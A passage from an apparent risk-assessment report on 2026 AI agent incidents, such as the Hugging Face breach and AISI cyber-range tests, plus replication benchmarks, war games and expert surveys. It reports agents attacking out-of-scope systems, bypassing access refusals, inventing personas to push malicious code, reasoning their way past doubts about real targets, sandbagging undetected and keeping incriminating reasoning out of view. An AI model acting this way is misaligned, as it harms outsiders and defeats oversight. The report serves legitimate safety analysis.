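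OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. Agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed later that month. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an improvised message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the package service failed on 4 July, engineers repaired and rebuilt it, which also erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the managers who led the repair did not know what the agents had been using the board for.

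For a national security assessor, the delay may be the most important part of the case. The victim had good evidence of a skilled intruder but no way of knowing that nobody had sent it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought the breach would then have become an international crisis. The American developer cooperated and confessed within five days of the victim's disclosure. A foreign developer might not cooperate or confess, or officials might not believe it if it did.

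### Damage and response

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a statement quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. They also launched attacks from an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

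Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and by 25 July had ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It later paused some training of its newest models, and it now requires automated monitoring of its most capable agents' written reasoning during training and testing. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

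OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the setup it uses for customers can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. Both claims are encouraging, but they come from the developer. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor, which may still miss new kinds of incident.

METR's inquiry also had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR reported that no undisclosed removal mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could not question the main model, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR also acknowledged considering the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

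### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor, they had live internet access, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

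The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 first suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one.

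Several later cases began with ordinary web research. The Indian Express' *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites* describes an OpenAI agent that hit an access barrier on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and tried other routes until it got in. Other OpenAI agents looking for reliable public information bypassed protections on American government websites. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper that monitoring should look for agents that are refused access and then try again in another way.

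OpenAI and Transluce, an independent research laboratory, both provided information on the American cases. Transluce found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's civil rights website. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, which relays the Associated Press, Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on other federal and state websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

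The visa case became public in October. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted applications to the real State Department site after practice environments failed to load, and that a new White House task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure of such behaviour. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents also sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip may have been harmless, but it could have led officers to act against a real person.

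| Date and developer | System reached | Reported harm | Time to detection | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers | Passwords and private code taken, five customer datasets accessed | About two days for the victim, nine for OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| From April 2026, Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | One company's infrastructure | Passwords taken, access to several hundred rows of data | Up to three months | Anthropic, 30 July |
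| From April 2026, Anthropic (Mythos 5) | 15 systems that installed a malicious package | A security company's passwords taken and used | Up to three months | Anthropic, 30 July |
| From April 2026, Anthropic (unreleased model) | One company's web application | Unauthorised access | Up to three months | Anthropic, 30 July |
| 2026, Meta | Real systems, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Meta, according to Axios |
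| June 2026, OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access, no evidence of access to patient records | Not stated; OpenAI told Australia on 10 September | Australian government, according to The Indian Express |
| 2026, OpenAI | Websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Census Bureau and Education Department | Public data collected and some republished, one failed attack | Not stated | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September, according to The Insider |
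| 2026, OpenAI | Third-party websites | 53 ChatGPT users' images leaked | Not stated | OpenAI, 25 September, according to The Indian Express |
| September 2026, OpenAI | An outside chatbot, from a restricted environment | None reported | 15 minutes | OpenAI, according to The Indian Express |
| May and August 2026, Anthropic | State Department visa website | 20 incomplete applications | Not stated | Press reports in October, including Cross |
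| 2026, Anthropic | Philadelphia police | A false homicide tip | Not stated | The New York Times, according to Political Wire |

### How close the incidents came to catastrophe

None of these incidents, including the Replit deletion, comes near the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in the California and New York laws. The accounts of the Hugging Face breach don't include a cost. If investigating it and rebuilding the systems cost $10 million, that would be a hundredth of the legal threshold and a tenth of the lowest monetary threshold in the 2011 national risk assessment, $100 million. At that cost, the breach would score about 47 on the scale that Stix and colleagues devised, where loss of control starts at 62.

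The harm from the leaked images and false visa forms is harder to value in money, but it is small on any of the scales. The harm from the malicious software package depended most on chance. Fifteen systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available, and the agent had no control over which ones did.

Definitions that don't depend on the size of the harm give a different result. The Hugging Face breach meets the European definition of loss of control, because for days nobody at OpenAI could reliably direct the agents. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. The breach would probably count as a "critical safety incident" under the proposed FRONTIER Act.

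### What incident databases add

Incident databases can show which causes of harm recur across many events. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used cases from the public AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three involve intent: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from integration, which results from how people fit a system into its surroundings.

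The Hugging Face breach involved at least two of the unintentional mechanisms, because the agents acted outside their task and staff let the test continue after the June alert. Better training of the agents might have prevented the first failure but would not have prevented the second. An assessor who records only one cause will therefore miss one of the remedies.

Incident databases are much less useful for estimating how often accidents happen, because many of their entries come from the press. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on Lemkin's case includes a news article, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and the case became known because Lemkin described it on social media. A less public customer might have restored the data without telling anyone.

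The number of entries can also differ from the number of events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that has two entries on the same Anthropic breaches, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AI software wrote the summaries in both. Counting entries would give two incidents, although the breaches affected three organisations in six test runs.

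Self-reporting distorts the record further. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. There would be no record of these breaches if Anthropic had not looked for them, so a developer with no reported incidents may be safer than its competitors or may not have searched. Some known cases also remain secret. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC, OpenAI notified dozens of institutions about its agents' behaviour on their websites, but several asked it not to name them.

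One disclosure prompted other companies to search for incidents, and they found older ones. The cluster of disclosures since July 2026 therefore cannot show that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer. According to Ekonomist's *OpenAI kabul etti*, OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' past activity month by month and could take several more months to finish. The number of known incidents from 2026 will probably keep rising even if agents' behaviour improves.

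Incident reports usually omit the total amount of use. Anthropic's review is an exception. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 43 intrusions. But four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and attacked the same company, so the six are not independent events. The rate also applies only to tests in which the agent could have obtained internet access, and it is of little use for estimating the risk from agents that book flights or write invoices.

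More systematic records could fix some of this. METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. METR wants companies to log such events routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Logs would be most useful if they also recorded how many agents ran, for how long and with what permissions.

### Near misses or contained failures

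OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", which implies that it was a near miss. For such an event to become a catastrophe, agents would have to leave their permitted environment, enter someone else's system, find something there that many people depend on, and do damage that nobody could stop in time or easily undo. The agents at OpenAI completed the first two steps and partly completed the third, since many developers use the models that Hugging Face hosts. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to its software, though the change never reached a released product. A harmful change in a released product could have affected many users at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

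Counting harmless incidents, such as AI agents that end up on government websites by mistake, could mislead us about the risk of disaster, because small and large accidents often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005, because preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. In 1931 the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every major injury in a factory there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If a fixed ratio of this kind held for AI agents, we could predict disasters by counting harmless incidents.

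The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if a hundred independent incidents had passed without a catastrophe, a true rate of up to about 3 per cent per incident would still be statistically plausible.

Anthropic interprets its own cases more optimistically, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had false information about where they were, and it says the safeguards in customers' versions would have blocked their actions. Much of the 2026 record fits this view. Most of the cases with a known setting happened during developers' own training and testing, often with safeguards switched off. The damage was limited, and companies changed their procedures afterwards. Anthropic also notes that only the newest of its three models stopped when it recognised a real target. This would fit a trend towards better behaviour,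 but Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish one.

Most cases happened in tests, but this is only partly reassuring. Developers have to test each new model before they know how dangerous it is, and they will keep switching safeguards off to measure its full ability. The most capable and least understood agents therefore run in test environments. Anthropic's explanation also fits its hacking exercises better than it fits the Medicare case, in which an agent with a research task continued past a refusal.

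The detection times of nine days in July and 15 minutes in September do not show that detection improved, because incidents that are detected quickly enter the record first. If monitors missed another incident in September, it may not come to light until next year, and until then September will look better than it was. The visa forms from May and August, for example, became public only in October. A fair comparison would wait until the searches for each month were complete and would include the incidents that monitors missed.

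The evidence partly supports viewing these incidents as near misses, because it shows that agents can leave their assigned task and reach systems belonging to people who know nothing about the agents. It does not yet show that agents could or would do catastrophic damage there. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances.

The near-miss reading would be considerably stronger if a deployed agent entered an essential service with every safeguard running, if agents hid their actions from people and not only from a scorer, or if they kept working after an operator tried to stop them. The more optimistic reading would gain support if newer models entered fewer real systems than older ones in the same controlled test, and if outside investigators with full access to the logs found nothing that the companies had missed. Transluce's discoveries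 on government websites are some evidence against the second condition, and the outside auditors that OpenAI and Anthropic promised had not yet started work when Ekonomist reported on them.

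## Experiments and simulations

Researchers can repeat a test they built, change one condition and count the results, whereas investigators cannot rerun a real incident to see whether it would happen again. Research on AI accidents uses three designs: tests of AI agents on simulated computer networks, crisis games in which language models play governments, and tabletop exercises in which officials talk through an emergency.

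### Skills for self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced AI systems since November 2023. One of its benchmarks, RepliBench, measures skills that an agent would need to keep copies of itself running on outside computers. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining the files that make up the model, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it there. In one task, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

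AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

To copy itself, an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that it would succeed six times out of ten. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, its chance of passing all four would be about 13 per cent (0.6⁴). The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place, and for a given average score, such differences between stages lower the chance of passing them all. An agent that could retry after a failure would do better. The tasks were simplified, and some used imitations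 of payment processors and cloud providers.

AISI concludes from RepliBench only that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate. A model that can do them all might still fail in the real world, so the benchmark becomes less useful as scores rise, because high scores don't establish that a model is dangerous. It also doesn't cover long-term survival, the weakest step in the replication scenario, or measure whether a model would try to copy itself without being asked. In 2025 AISI had no evidence of any model doing so.

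### Agents that leave their assigned network

In July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to retrieve a piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had live internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations.

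| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8 per cent, but it varied widely between models, from 21 per cent for Mythos 5 to 3 per cent for Sol. The other five models had no cases in a combined 44 runs, though their combined true rate could still be up to about 7 per cent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. A repeat of the experiment could therefore produce a very different count.

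In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

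The set-up partly explains the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. OpenAI points out that AISI had listed which networks were in scope but had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Neither explanation is complete, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still acted against outsiders.

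AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, in a similar but entirely simulated situation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the classifiers. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

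Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A company that relies on agents to ask before doing something dangerous would need to make sure that a person answers.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two results can both be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's task required hacking and made out-of-scope targets available. AISI's main figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the increase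 may reflect greater skill, although Astra carried out other unsanctioned activities more often too. An assessor should therefore treat such a rate as describing a model in a particular task, not as a general measure of the model's safety.

### Tests that models recognise

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the September result. A model that notices signs of a test may behave differently from how it would behave elsewhere. Suppose that a model takes its targets to be simulated in a share *q* of runs. The rate that researchers observe is then

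observed rate = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

where *s* is the attack rate when the model thinks the targets are simulated and *r* is the rate when it thinks they are real. If *q* were 0.9, an observed rate of 29.2 per cent would be compatible with any value of *r* from 0 to 100 per cent.

Agents can mistake the real world for a test, so real accidents depend on more than *r*. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the misconfigured exercises that Anthropic disclosed, and during AISI's July test it again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise.

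Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this reasoning explained the attacks. They built simulated copies of the July test and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reported in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that in some versions the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall.

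AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's arguments are biased towards whatever lets it finish the task. One piece of evidence is that the model's mistaken arguments always led to the conclusion that the targets were simulated, never real. Honest confusion might produce errors in both directions, though a model that strongly expects to be tested could also make one-sided errors. Another weakness of the experiments is that the targets in these copies really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even though its reasons were bad, and it may have noticed real clues. That defence does not apply to the original July test, where the maintainer was a real person.

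Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its targets are simulated. This seems right for assessing accidents, because a model that readily persuades itself that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not it sincerely believes this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses the July test, partly through replays, in which researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen moment and let a model continue from there many times. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one such moment, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies to runs that had already come close to an attack, so it is weak evidence of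 how often runs get that far. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Researchers usually look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model recognised a test without writing this down, researchers would underestimate *q*.

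### Biases in opposite directions

Switching off safeguards raises the measured rate above what customers would experience, since they are designed to block such attacks. The measured rate overstates the rate in developers' own tests much less, because those tests often run without safeguards too.

Artificial tasks can bias results in either direction. A nearly impossible puzzle gives an agent more reason to look for a forbidden route than most office work does, which raises the rate of bad behaviour. But AISI has found that standard limits on computing power make agents look less capable than they are, and a short test may end before problems appear. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model emerged only during monitored use inside the company,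 after the 24-hour review that preceded wider internal release.

Models could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. AISI's Trends Report describes a search of more than 2,700 test transcripts, which found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Some models can sandbag when researchers tell them to, and Astra did so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

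Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, so the 29.2 per cent figure can't be converted into the chance that a deployed agent will attack an outsider. Comparisons between models under the same conditions are more reliable, but test awareness can distort them too if newer models recognise tests more often.

A more recent test measured only what agents can do. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Sol never succeeded. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

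Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the Zero Energy result. The network was small, no security team was watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

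Tests of AI agents show that current agents can break into some defended networks and that some will go beyond their task. This is good evidence for the first steps of several accident scenarios, including those in which an agent exceeds its authority in an essential service or agents spread to outside computers. The tests do not measure whether a hospital or power company could recover, and they do not cover the gradual loss of human influence over decades. They also do not cover the blackout caused by false data, because the software in that scenario had no forbidden action to take.

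### Language models playing governments

Other experiments concern wars that nobody wants. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model each play a fictional country for 14 simulated days, while another model described the consequences of their moves. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

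The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening talks to launching nuclear weapons. To measure escalation, the researchers gave each type of action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping to the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. These weights are a judgment, and few governments would accept the implication that 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike.

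All five models escalated at least sometimes, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Governments would be unlikely to use such a version as an adviser. The other models are long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest, as the design that later work built on.

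Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In each game, two models led opposing nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

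Payne measured escalation by how far the models climbed a ladder of actions based on the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder runs from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions.

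In 86 per cent of the games, an accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen. The simulation produced these accidents at random, so their frequency reflects Payne's settings. With an average of about 16 turns a game, a 12 per cent chance of an accident on each turn would affect about 86 per cent of games. It is more useful to examine how a model responds when its opponent appears to have escalated and cannot be trusted to explain why. American officials worried about a similar Soviet reaction after their false alarms.

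GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A test with only one of these conditions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model. Military planners would need to know this before using such a system for advice, because real crises often have deadlines.

Payne's 95 per cent should not be treated as a forecast. The 21 games involved only three models and one simulation, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent observations of how AI behaves in a crisis. The rules may also have encouraged escalation by heavily penalising the loss of territory and making concessions unattractive. When the input indicates that the scenario is a game, a language model may follow the conventions of strategy books and thrillers. Decisions in the simulation also kill nobody, and no general, ally or voter can object to them.

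Comparing the models with people would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The differences depended on the model and on whether it had to simulate a discussion among the players before deciding. Payne's games had no human players. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of American war games from the Cold War, found that the participating officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Payne's models were more willing to use them, but the scenarios and rules were too different for a firm comparison.

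Even a perfect simulation would describe only what happens after a government has given a language model influence over its decisions. The more realistic concern is a model that advises a hurried official, and none of these games tested how much weight an official would give its advice. Experience with the Patriot system suggests that officials could give such advice too much weight.

The crisis games are most relevant to the flash-war argument and to the scenario in which a military AI sets off skirmishes in Southeast Asia. In that scenario, the AI first misreads Chinese manoeuvres, but the models in the games receive written descriptions of events and never have to interpret a radar image. The games therefore don't test the misreading that starts the false-warning scenarios. They are also not relevant to infrastructure accidents or self-copying agents.

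### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, organisers describe an emergency to people who play themselves or other officials, then add new information as the players make decisions. No AI system has to be running. The results concern who has the authority to act, what information they need and whom they would call.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In one exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants played senior members of the National Security Council during a wave of damaging cyberattacks. They did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own was responsible. The responses they preferred depended heavily on which of these was responsible.

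Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when it could describe its intruder but not identify it. The exercise took place before that breach, so the similarity is some evidence that the organisers had chosen a realistic difficulty. If organisers told participants at the start that an AI was responsible, the exercise would skip what may be the hardest part of the response.

The Institute for Security and Technology has held two exercises. It judges loss of control by whether people could still limit the damage, which a tabletop exercise can examine. Players may discover, for example, that nobody in the room has the authority to order a data centre to shut down. The exercise cannot show whether an AI would resist that order, because the organisers decide this in advance.

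The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises in 2024 with AI companies and other agencies, the first with more than 50 experts and the second with about 150 participants. The exercises dealt with security incidents involving AI systems and helped CISA write a guide for sharing information about such incidents. The guide is a modest but practical result that does not depend on whether the scenarios were likely.

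*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies competing to develop powerful AI. Players often raced each other, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between rivals with strong reasons to compete. The sessions cannot show how likely a race is in reality, because the evidence comes from the facilitators' experience of running the game and the rules determine how much a player gains by racing.

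Most exercises have no comparison group. If a team responds slowly, an observer cannot tell whether the cause was the scenario, the players or the institutions they represented. Organisers could learn more by giving the same emergency to several teams and changing one fact, such as whether the developer has confirmed that its agent is responsible. They could then compare how long the teams took to contact the developer and which systems they disconnected. These exercises would still leave out much of a real response, since players do not have to wait for log files, reach a chief executive at night or go without sleep for three days.

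Tabletop exercises can cover almost any accident in which people have time to respond, including blackouts, breaches and spreading agents. They are much less useful for an accident that is over in seconds, such as the false-data blackout, except for studying the recovery. A slow loss of human influence is also hard to simulate in a short exercise, because there may be no moment when anyone would call an emergency meeting.

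## What surveys and numerical models say about likelihood

Experiments and exercises show how an accident might unfold, but not how likely one is. Researchers have tried to estimate that likelihood by surveying experts and building numerical models. The experts' estimates are often high, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more. The models can't resolve these differences, but they show which assumptions cause them.

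### A panel of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study mentioned earlier, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 categories of risk over the five years to September 2030. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After the first round, the experts saw each other's ratings and anonymous explanations before answering again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

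For each category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An accident with up to 99 casualties is level 3, and a larger one is level 4. Level 5 starts at the study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion. It also covers a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust, so a 10 per cent chance of level 5 includes outcomes that kill fewer than a million people.

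The experts did this for two possible futures. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five categories with the highest mean severity, followed by misalignment.

| Category | Kind of harm | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation |
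|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Accident, misalignment and misuse | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | Mostly accident | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | Accident | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% |

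Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No category fell below 5 per cent.

The order of the top five means little, because their mean scores are within 0.05 points of each other. The mean is also a poor summary of danger. A risk certain to reach level 3 has the same mean as one equally likely to reach level 1 or level 5, even though only the second could kill a million people.

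The top category is also the least useful for assessing accidents. It covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misalignment or malfunction. An expert who gave it 20 per cent might have been thinking almost entirely of terrorists or of accidents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category, since an AI that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The study therefore provides no separate ranking for accidents. Its figure for misalignment comes closest, but excludes pure malfunctions.

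Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates for the 18 categories as if they were independent, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the categories were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The overall chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single category, if the categories all described the same few disasters.

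The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 163 led to completed surveys, and the people who responded may have been more worried than those who didn't. Experts also rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, and people who specialise in a danger may rate it as more severe than others would. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five categories that stayed above 10 per cent.

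The order differed from the severity ranking when all respondents could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI, which resembles the misplaced trust behind the Patriot shootdowns, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

### Security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who might have to respond to an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations, mainly through professional networks, and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Eighty-seven per cent of the respondents had worked for the U.S. government, and half of these had worked there for at least ten years.

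In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Some of this spread may come from the wording, since the published version does not define "outside human control". A respondent thinking of the European definition could reasonably have answered close to 100 per cent, because a coding agent had already wiped a database against instructions. The answer might have been very low if the respondent had an irrecoverable loss of control in mind.

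Respondents also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Most chose lower figures, often between 1 and 5 per cent, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. As a group, the respondents evidently expected most losses of control to fall far short of a catastrophe.

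The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the answers cannot reflect most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026. The same people might answer differently now.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, led with the finding that most national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This finding is based on the 56 respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions, choosing ranges rather than exact figures. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk lower. The majority was therefore 34 of the 56 (61 per cent), or 31 per cent of everyone surveyed. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage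 points either way, so the true share could be below half.

The survey respondents were not a random sample, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that arises if the people who accept the invitation are unusually interested in AI risk, so the foreword is wrong to present the sample size as a protection against bias.

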